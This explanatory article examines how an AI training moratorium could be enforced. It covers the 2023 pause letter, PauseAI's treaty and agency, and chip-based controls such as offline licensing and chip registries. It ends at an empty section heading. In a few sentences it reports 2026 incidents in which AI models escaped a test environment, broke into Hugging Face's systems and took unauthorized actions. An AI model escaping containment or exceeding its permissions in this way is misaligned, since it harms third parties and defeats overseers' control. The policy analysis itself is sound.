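# How PauseAI and other pause advocates would enforce a global moratorium on AI training

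## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training AI systems above a stated limit. Companies can adopt one voluntarily, or governments can impose one by law or treaty. The idea became a public campaign in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that tens of thousands of people signed. Other groups have since written more detailed plans involving treaties, inspectors and controls on computer chips. Much of the argument about these plans concerns enforcement: who would set the limit, how anyone would detect a violation, and what would happen to the violator.

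### Compute, verification and enforcement

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, before anyone uses the model. The computing power it takes is called compute, and the size of a run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Suppose a run takes 10^25 FLOP, and one AI chip (a processor, usually a GPU, built for this kind of arithmetic) performs 10^14 FLOP a second. One chip would need about 3,000 years, while ten thousand chips working together would need about four months. These are round numbers for illustration, but they fit what the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) reported about the leading models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, which took thousands of specialised chips running for months.

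People who want to limit AI development tend to propose limits on compute. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which the rules ban a training run or require approval for it. Any such rule needs both verification, which means checking whether the parties comply, and enforcement, which means preventing violations, or punishing and stopping them once they are found. A government may be capable of only one of these. It might detect a forbidden run in another country but have no way to stop it, or it might have heavy fines in law but not know who owes them.

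### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Governments were to set up new regulators and track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and of Elon Musk.

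The letter contains almost no plan for enforcement. Its limit is systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took, so a rival laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit from outside estimates. The letter provides for no inspectors or penalties, and it does not specify which governments would impose the fallback moratorium or under what law.

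The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, adds a little detail about how a pause could work. The institute's staff wrote that most researchers agree the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the model is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which they did not specify. They thought the task was small because only "a very small pool of actors" could train at that scale, and they suspected that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. They answered the worry that other countries would use the time to catch up by saying that six months is not long enough.

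They took their precedent from biology. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) because of possible hazards, and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 leading researchers and government experts prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for the rest. Asilomar shows that a research community can stop its own work for a while. How far this applies to AI is doubtful, because the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1975, whereas the AI laboratories in the FAQ are companies racing one another.

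The staff also conceded in the same FAQ that the governance measures in the letter would take longer than six months. A pause short enough that no rival can catch up is therefore too short to build the institutions that would maintain it. PauseAI, a campaign group with its own treaty proposal, rejected the fixed six-month term.

### The April brief

On 12 April, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause*, which makes seven recommendations to governments, whether or not the laboratories heeded the letter. The recommendation on compute contains most of the material on enforcement. The Institute reasoned that compute is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms because officials can measure it and the supply chain for advanced chips is highly centralised.

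Under the scheme, a company that wanted a large amount of specialised computing power would first have to complete a risk assessment, with a detailed plan for limiting the risks. Governments would monitor how data centres on their territory used compute. Firms that sell high-performance components in volume, and cloud companies that rent out large amounts of computing, would have to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would alert regulators to an unauthorised large training run. The institute pointed to a detailed proposal for this by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard.

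The customer checks address gaps in American export rules. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences to export many advanced chips and related components, but only to certain destinations. The rules gave officials little information about chips accumulating inside the United States. Companies in the restricted destinations had also got around the rules by training on machines leased from cloud providers, which shows that a control on chip sales fails if nobody monitors chip rentals.

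National AI agencies would run all this, following a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek that gives an agency the power to define a threshold, require impact assessments and act on the risks it finds. An international body would eventually coordinate the agencies. The brief gives little detail on punishment. Beyond the agency's unspecified "enforcement authority", the main financial sanction is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes regardless of fault. Under that rule, a company that trained far above the limit and harmed nobody would owe nothing. The institute designed a licensing system, which a government could turn into a pause by refusing every applicant, though the brief does not discuss this. The institute acknowledged that governments might not manage the whole programme within six months.

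### Villasenor's objections

John Villasenor, a professor of electrical engineering, law and public policy at UCLA, criticized the letter in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by Brookings. The excerpt reprinted in his *Pros and Cons of Regulating AI* (2024) dates the piece to 11 April 2023, one day before the brief, so his objections address only the letter. Some of them may not apply to the brief's more detailed plan.

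The legal objection mostly holds up. Villasenor wrote that no federal or state body had clear authority to halt the training of large AI systems, and that any attempt would immediately be challenged in court. A good, though untested, argument holds that the First Amendment gives a company the right to train a model on lawfully obtained data. The institute in effect answered that an agency with the power to halt training should be created, which conceded that none existed. The federal government has since found some ways to intervene. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of another. But those interventions concerned access to finished models. The power to block a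 training run was still only a proposal in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Villasenor next predicted that a moratorium would rely on self-reporting. He expected that the government would not raid companies and would lack the people and tools to verify compliance. It would instead ask companies and universities to certify that they were not doing forbidden work, but would have no easy way to list who had to certify. The brief's approach is better here because chip sellers and cloud firms that know their customers can supply the list. Their records are also company reports, but a laboratory that filed a false certificate would need its suppliers' records to match it.

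Villasenor's Brookings piece combines claims about detection that should be judged separately. Villasenor argued that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward, because AI is unlike nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges are scarce, hard to work with and have very few uses, while data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses.

The objection that chips are easy to get was wrong for the training runs the letter covered. Someone has to sell, house and power thousands of specialised chips for months. Inspectors would also have had few places to look, because an outside estimate cited by the institute put GPT-4's training compute at about eight times that of the next largest model. The objection that the chips also have lawful uses is much stronger. An inspector who finds ten thousand chips in a data centre may not be able to tell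 from the outside whether they are being used for a forbidden run or a permitted job. Firmware alerts were supposed to reveal the difference, but in April 2023 they were still only a proposal.

The claim that no agency had the means to check was true. In spring 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the main federal documents on AI as non-binding and noted that the Federal Trade Commission's warnings had not yet led to concrete action. A year later Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and still found significant gaps between what governments wanted to do and the technical tools for doing it. So the obstacle in 2023 was mostly a lack of institutions and tools. These take years to build, but lacking them is a different problem from training runs being undetectable.

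Villasenor also asked where the limit would lie, who would measure it, and whether a moratorium would cover only training or also research that makes powerful AI possible with less training. The FAQ proposed FLOP as the unit, and the brief left an agency to set the number. The institute gave no answer on research, though it acknowledged that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources a given model needs. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore allows more capable models each year unless someone keeps lowering it.

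Last, an American moratorium would not bind other countries. The institute replied that six months is too short for others to catch up, but that holds only if the pause ends on time, and Villasenor expected a fight over extending it as the date approached. A treaty is the obvious remedy, though other critics doubted that too. In *Stop the AI Pause*, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole noted that the Soviet Union had ignored the ban on biological weapons programmes and raced ahead. The institute's brief, however, listed the same ban as a success. The convention has no inspectorate, so it is poor evidence of how a treaty with one would work, and it does not show that signatures alone are enough.

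### From the letter to the delays of 2026

No laboratory paused in 2023. Writing for the institute on the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) admitted in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up, and concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". The letter's failure is little evidence about whether a moratorium can work, since no one had tried to impose one. It does show that a request was not enough when no company had any assurance that the others would pause.

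The companies' own staff took up that point in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Days later employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They wrote that the world lacked such tools and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. After talking to many of the signatories, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan, "They don't want a pause."

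The statement supports the institute's position but is also embarrassing for it. People inside the laboratories now agreed that a halt has to include all the key actors and that outsiders must be able to check it. They also confirmed that, more than three years after the letter, nobody had built the means to do this. Their testimony should be treated with some caution, because believing that it cannot stop alone is convenient for a company that would rather not stop. When Anthropic floated a coordinated pause earlier, in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it did not look like a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

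Some companies later paused some of their training voluntarily. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents with its own models. It had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. The same month, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the laboratories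 to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify, close to what the 2023 signatories had asked for.

The largest voluntary step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). No incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

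*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the only estimate so far of the six-week delay's effect. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thought slightly too low. The effect seems to be this small because Anthropic's research continues while the large training run waits. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. The same forecasters estimate that keeping this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. These estimates come from one model and have wide uncertainty. If they are even roughly right, Villasenor's question about related research matters more than it did in 2023, because the letter's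 signatories had asked for a halt to large training runs but for nothing that would stop the research between them.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the delay is real. Under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover, someone would blow the whistle. Whistleblowing is also Villasenor's detection method, but here it is used to support the claim of a company that wants to be believed. Anthropic has begun to host outside evaluators and give them roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators might be able to settle such questions, though they are there at the company's invitation.

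Anthropic has shown that one laboratory can hold back a run without waiting for its rivals, at least for a few weeks. It chose the length and terms itself, and its lead limits how much further it can go. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company or country that wants to stay ahead can pause for about as long as its lead lasts. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who signed the 2023 letter, found the 14-day promise inadequate almost beyond words. Lifland was more polite about Anthropic's steps but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

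## PauseAI's proposal for a treaty and an international agency

PauseAI has campaigned for an international agreement since shortly after the open letter appeared. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, according to the Longterm Wiki, and it has grown into a network of volunteers and national chapters. It wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

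The pause would have no fixed length. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, a page of replies to critics, gives two conditions for ending it. One is a broad consensus that people know how to develop the most advanced AI safely. The other is that "provably safe AI" has become possible. These conditions differ because a consensus could form without any proof, and PauseAI does not say who would judge either one. PauseAI also accepts in its treaty proposal that the safety problem may be unsolvable, in which case the pause would be permanent.

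### The campaign

According to PauseAI's own list of events, the group protested at Microsoft in Brussels and at Google DeepMind in its first weeks to demand a summit on pausing AI. Governments later held AI summits, though not about a pause, and PauseAI organised protests around the ones at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Paris in 2025. The list gives a crowd of about 500 for a march in London early in 2026. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes give 300 for what seems to be the same march. They also put the group's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, across more than 15 countries.

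In November 2026 PauseAI and its allies appealed to several governments within three weeks. About 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November, a day before the German government's digital summit. According to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), they asked Germany to start negotiating an agreement together with other EU states and partners such as Britain. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had already suggested an oversight authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the group wanted the government to act on that suggestion.

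The Paris march, called for 14 November, was aimed at the two leading AI powers. Its planned route ran from the US embassy to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at a summit in China a few days later, and the organisers wanted them to agree to end the AI arms race. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, described the demand as an international treaty. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi wanted to cooperate on safety.

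Two days later PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street in London. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported that hundreds of people called for stricter rules. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported a crowd of around 1,000 demanding a formal moratorium on advanced systems.

These are small crowds for such a large demand. The group thinks politicians who privately agree with it need to see support from voters before they can act. da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them roughly the same thing in February 2026. They also write that PauseAI leaves most policy drafting to other organisations, which may be why its treaty proposal is only a couple of pages long and leaves much unspecified.

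### How the agency would work

The treaty would create an international agency inspired by the IAEA, which PauseAI (2026) calls the AI Safety Agency (AISA) in the April 2026 version of its proposal. Developers would need the agency's approval before training a model above a certain size, and the training would be overseen. They would need a second approval to deploy the finished model, which would depend on independent testers finding no dangerous capabilities. Inspectors would search for undeclared training runs, using methods that range from chip tracking to whistleblowers.

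Under the treaty's strictest rule, a model that crosses any one of three limits could be trained only if someone could guarantee its safety. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) set the limits at 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, which are set during training), 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. A developer can get under the parameter limit by training a smaller model for longer, but this uses more FLOP. Better algorithms can get a model under both the parameter and compute limits, and then only the capability limit could apply.

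In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, so the threshold barely changed, but anyone could now run the test. MMLU is still a weak test for this purpose because it measures knowledge, whereas PauseAI is most worried about abilities such as manipulating people and planning strategically. A developer could also train a model to answer badly. And the rule depends on predicting a model's score before training it, which PauseAI admits is hard.

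DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows why the proposal still needs some test of this kind. It has 671 billion parameters, which is below the limit. It uses 37 billion of them at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute limit. The model would therefore have met the size and compute limits, but the MMLU score DeepSeek reported, 88.5%, would have exceeded the limit on test performance.

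The leading models now far exceed the proposed limits. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4, the model PauseAI used as its yardstick, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is over the compute limit. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP a second, would pass the limit of 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours, and companies have had clusters of roughly that size since 2024. Every leading model of late 2026 is much more capable than GPT-4. If countries signed the treaty today, nobody could train another model like those already on sale unless someone could guarantee its safety.

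PauseAI Deutschland does not want to abolish today's AI. If existing models stayed in use, the countries that have them would keep an advantage that other countries could not legally match. Nuclear states have a similar privilege under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments have resented it for decades. The advantage in AI would make it harder for PauseAI to win over every country, as it hopes to do.

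Both versions of the proposal also give one billion parameters, a thousandth of the upper limit, as an example of the size at which a training run should need the agency's approval. OpenAI's GPT-2 was already larger than that in 2019. With 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, training a one-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or two weeks on a single chip performing 10^14 FLOP a second. Inspectors cannot realistically look for one chip in a university office the way they can look for a building with ten thousand chips. PauseAI may have meant the figure only as a placeholder. If it meant the figure literally, the agency would have to process applications from a very large number of students and small companies, and it could not detect the ones who never applied.

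### Countries that refuse

The proposal of October 2024 required every UN member state to sign. By February 2025 PauseAI had lost patience with ordinary diplomacy, because the summits had produced nothing legally binding and treaties take years. It wanted a fast new process that included the US and China and that no single country could veto, but the process still needed "buy-in from all countries". These requirements are hard to reconcile, because under international law a treaty generally binds only the states that join it. If a country refuses, the others can go ahead without it, but then they need some way to make it comply.

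PauseAI says economic sanctions "may be sufficient" as punishment, "but military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases". It does not define an extreme case or specify who would order the intervention. The IAEA is not much help as a model here because it inspects and reports but leaves punishment to the UN Security Council. The US and China are permanent members of the Council, and each can veto its sanctions. A treaty process without vetoes would not remove those vetoes, so the two countries most able to train a forbidden model would also be the hardest to punish.

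The most damaging sanction would probably be to cut off a country's supply of AI chips. PauseAI believes the US, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply to do this. It might work against a country that has to import its chips, but hardly against the United States. The proposal also includes no penalty for a company that trains without approval, presumably leaving that to national law. The proposal would make developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems, but a secret training run might not lead to any such crime.

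Under the 2026 version, a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system even after it had been judged safe, and could object to the instructions or values its builders had given it. This may make the treaty more attractive to countries with no AI industry, which would otherwise have little say over what happened after the pause.

PauseAI also tells individual countries to pause immediately, especially the United States, or California on its own. Yet the same proposal says nobody can expect a country to hold back for long while its rivals continue. PauseAI warns that a national pause could be worse than no pause if it lets "potentially worse actors" get ahead. These positions are consistent only if the national pause is short and leads quickly to a treaty. An American pause would stop most of the leading companies, but only for as long as the country's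 lead over China lasted. Da Rui and Fournes accept that pausing alone "is no long-term answer", but the proposal contains no date or condition for ending a national pause if the treaty never comes.

### Limits on algorithms and hardware

PauseAI expects training to become so cheap that people will one day be able to produce a potentially superintelligent model (one far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks) for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore also asks governments to consider restricting the publication of algorithms that make training or running models much more efficient, and limiting advances in hardware, including lithography (the printing of circuits onto chips), chip design, and newer technologies such as photonic and quantum computing.

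The 2024 PauseAI text suggests policing publications the way governments police illegal pornography. The 2026 version instead cites biosecurity, where it says restrictions on dangerous research have worked quite well. Neither comparison is close, because a new training method can be a page of mathematics that another researcher can describe in different words or find independently. Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a publication ban would mainly affect universities and open-source developers, while the companies' internal research continued. PauseAI also supports a pause on algorithmic improvements, but concedes that it would be harder to enforce than limits on compute, "because hardware is easier to trace than software".

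The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* extends the point about knowledge. When Anthropic was forced to suspend its models in June 2026, the company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability in question. The article concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI and give up on stopping the technology. The case is limited evidence against a treaty, because the suspension order didn't cover Anthropic's rivals and a treaty would be meant to. But the article is right that inspectors cannot take back a method once it has spread, and each such method means they have to detect smaller amounts of hardware.

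### The objections of 2023

Many of the main objections to a plan like PauseAI's came up in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, asked readers to judge the pause that governments would actually adopt, which might be quite different from the ideal one. Belrose thought the actual pause would not be international, because each country could gain a great deal, economically and militarily, by staying out or by signing and then training in secret.

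PauseAI agrees about the incentives and calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, though all would do better if they all cooperated. It proposes a treaty with penalties. Da Rui and Fournes add that the race is hard to stop partly because people believe nobody can stop it, and that countries will lose more by refusing to join as others sign. The second claim may be true of a middle power, but Trump's position in November 2026 suggests that it is not yet true of the United States, the country that matters most. So far, Belrose's prediction has held up better than the reply.

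The second objection is that a pause would drive the work underground. Researchers in a pausing country could rent chips in a country outside the agreement and train remotely, and those willing to do so would probably care less about safety. PauseAI replies that a large cluster needs too much energy and too conspicuous a building to hide, and that secret non-state groups would gather the resources at least a decade after the big companies. This reply is fairly convincing for criminal groups, but less so for a government that can hide a data centre on a military base or a host country that would not try to hide one. *Is a pause enforceable* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for treaty verification or an AI "off switch" and treats detecting hidden computing capacity as the problem on which the others depend.

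Belrose's third objection was hardware overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause and becomes available all at once when it ends. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it doubles four times in a ten-year pause. A laboratory with the same budget could then run a training job 16 times as large after the pause as before it. After a twenty-year pause, the job could be 256 times as large. Hardware would also improve without a pause, but developers would meet each doubling separately and have time to learn from it.

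The same rate gives an idea of how long a compute limit could last. If hardware alone improves, the cost of a training run would take about 25 years to fall from millions of dollars to thousands, because a thousandfold drop requires about ten doublings. Any faster decline would have to come from better algorithms, which PauseAI finds hardest to control.

PauseAI has two replies to the overhang itself. It would pause the relevant hardware improvements too, and it would not lift the pause until AI was safe, whatever chips were then available. Belrose had already argued that hardware research is politically much harder to stop, because the same chips are used in consumer electronics and scientific computing. The second reply works only if the pause ends as planned. If it ends because a large country withdraws, the extra computing power becomes available before the safety problem is solved. A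 pause might also reduce demand for AI chips and slow their improvement, so the figure of 16 is an illustration rather than a forecast.

Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope feared that a body strong enough to enforce a pause worldwide could become tyrannical. Belrose shared this fear and considered permanent global tyranny an existential risk in itself. An open-ended pause makes this worse because moratoria don't always end. Scientists lifted the one on recombinant DNA, but bans on human cloning show no sign of ending.

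PauseAI's proposal includes some protection against concentrated power. It does not put AI development under a single organisation, and the 2026 version gives countries a joint veto over deployment. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government, but how closely an AI agency would resemble it depends mostly on the threshold at which restrictions apply. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would be roughly similar to the IAEA's work. Enforcing a limit of one billion parameters, or a ban on algorithms that run on home computers, would require surveillance of ordinary people's computers and researchers' correspondence. PauseAI expects training to keep getting cheaper, so a pause that began with data centre inspections could end up requiring this surveillance.

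David Manheim, who also took part in the debate, defended a moratorium built in stages. Governments that start with reporting and inspection at the largest sites can test these measures before relying on them to enforce a ban, and can decide separately whether each further power is justified. Staging also weakens the objection that a pause has to be global from its first day. But it takes time, and PauseAI includes pausing too late in its own list of dangers and considers it the most likely failure.

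## PauseAI's plan to control training through chips

Punishing a forbidden training run afterwards would do little good if the model were as dangerous as PauseAI fears. The group therefore wants to make such runs physically difficult by controlling the chips they need. *Building the Pause Button*, a PauseAI web page that volunteers maintain, outlines the plan. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), whose eight authors include Meindertsma, develops it in more detail. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already described most of the eleven mechanisms in that paper in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

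The plan depends on training needing a large amount of hardware. PauseAI estimates that training GPT-4 took 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips at about $10,000 each, or $250 million in total. Few organisations can buy that many chips, and even fewer can make them.

### Choke points in the supply chain

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but one company, TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes these as the main choke points, meaning steps that only one or a few firms can perform.

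ASML's machines have remote kill switches, and PauseAI concludes from this that in some important ways the pause button already exists. But using them would only stop the production of new chips, while chips already in data centres would keep working.

PauseAI's account of China is out of date. It describes a 7-nanometre process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, with some 5-nanometre production and many defective chips. (Smaller nanometre figures label newer generations of chip technology.) By December 2025 SMIC was making 5-nanometre-class phone chips in volume without EUV machines, according to Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025). Huawei still used the older 7-nanometre-class process for its Ascend AI chips, and TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged the newer process unsuitable for data-centre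 chips because too few would work. In May 2026 Huawei announced a route to 1.4-nanometre chips. Fortune (2026) noted that making them in large quantities would defy the industry's consensus that anything at 5 nanometres or below needs EUV.

China is also building its own EUV machine. The prototype relies partly on parts salvaged from older machines, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. Tom's Hardware reported that the government wants chips from such a machine by 2028, but that Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML's monopoly could therefore support a pause of a few years, but PauseAI wants one with no end date. China may not even need EUV machines to break a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because the A100 was a 7-nanometre chip, and such chips can be made without EUV.

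### Controls inside the chip

Al Ramiah and colleagues sort their mechanisms into technical controls, tracing and regulation, and argue that a pause needs all three. They estimate how soon each technical control could be ready and how well it would resist tampering.

| Control | What it does | Readiness | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | A sealed supervisor processor enforces rules on an AI chip | Several years of research | High |
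| Hardware FLOP cap | The chip halts at a set amount of computation | Same as flexHEG | High |
| Offline licensing by firmware | The chip halts until it receives a new licence | Within a year | Low |
| Limits on connecting chips | Chips cannot form large, fast clusters | Less than a year | Medium |
| Model locking | A trained model runs only where an overseer permits | 1 to 5 years | High with secure hardware |

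The controls that could be ready soon are also the easiest to defeat, so a government that wanted to start a pause next year would have to use inspectors to compensate. Scher and Thiergart found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but thought that giving inspectors physical access to data centres could often replace them.

FlexHEG stands for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". Engineers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data. To enforce a FLOP cap, the processor would attach a receipt to every intermediate result showing how much computation produced it. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model. A simpler cap on each chip's computation would fail if a developer split the training run into pieces that each stayed below the cap.

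Connections between chips could be limited by using slower cables or by capping the number of chips that can exchange data. These limits work only if large training runs need fast connections, which is becoming less true because distributed training lets separate groups of chips work on the same model while exchanging relatively little data. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training reached comparable performance with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. They concede that this undermines the limits and recommend them only alongside controls that count total computation.

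With model locking, the chip encrypts the model during training, and the developer needs a key from an oversight body to release it. This would hinder theft and hasty releases, but it would do little to stop the developer from running a dangerous model inside the approved data centre, which is one of the cases PauseAI worries about most.

### Offline licensing

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for firmware that alerts regulators to a large training run. Offline licensing goes further. The chip performs a fixed amount of computation, then stops until it gets a new licence. The chip needs no internet connection, since the owner can transfer the licence to it as a file.

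In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a version for American export rules. It could be delivered through a firmware update. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a usage allowance. The chip checks that the regulator's cryptographic signature is genuine, that the licence is meant for that chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has already used. It then counts down the allowance as it runs and stops at zero.

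Suppose a company trains a model on 25,000 A100s, each with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and achieves 35% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP a second and reach 10^25 FLOP, the limit in PauseAI's treaty proposal, after about 42 days. If each chip's licence covers 10^20 FLOP, the licences run out after about 10.6 days, when the cluster has done a quarter of the computation the limit allows. The company has to request new licences three times before it reaches the limit, and the regulator can refuse each time.

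The same licence would be ineffective for a larger cluster. If 100,000 chips each hold a licence for 10^20 FLOP, together they can perform 10^25 FLOP before any licence needs renewal. The regulator therefore has to know how many chips a customer can use together, and license fewer FLOP per chip for bigger clusters.

Petrie's design also counts clock cycles instead of FLOP, because every chip can count them. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or a little over eight days on a chip running at 1.4 billion cycles a second. The chip uses up its cycles whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, so the regulator has to rely on the applicant or inspectors to know which it is doing.

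The chip's memory could also limit how short licences can be, because the most secure place to record used licences may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip has 50 and uses one for each licence over five years of continuous use, each licence has to last more than five weeks, which is most of the run in the example. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to send the regulator a new request each time, though this makes the system more complicated.

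Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months, and that more secure hardware could follow in two to four years. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100 chip already has the necessary security features. A determined owner could still attack the chips physically, but Petrie thought this might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. These obstacles may be enough to deter a company, but a government with its own laboratories would be much harder to stop, which probably justifies the "low" rating in the table.

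### Tracing and rationing

A licensing authority has to know who owns the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require every chip factory to report its output to a global registry and give each powerful chip a cryptographic identity. A chain of custody would record every sale and move. Regulators would track the lithography machines and other equipment needed to make chips, so nobody could build an unregistered supply. Cloud companies would vet their large customers, as the Future of Life Institute had also proposed.

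Regulation would add production quotas and export controls. The quotas would be modelled on the yearly limits that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets on the manufacture of controlled drugs. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota could lose its licence and its access to lithography machines. Quotas would also reduce the hardware overhang, since fewer chips would accumulate during the pause. But they would need the agreement of the countries that profit most from making chips.

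Smugglers already get AI chips past export controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Several governments had strong reasons to enforce the controls and still missed these chips, so a registry would presumably miss some too.

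### Ten ways to find a violation

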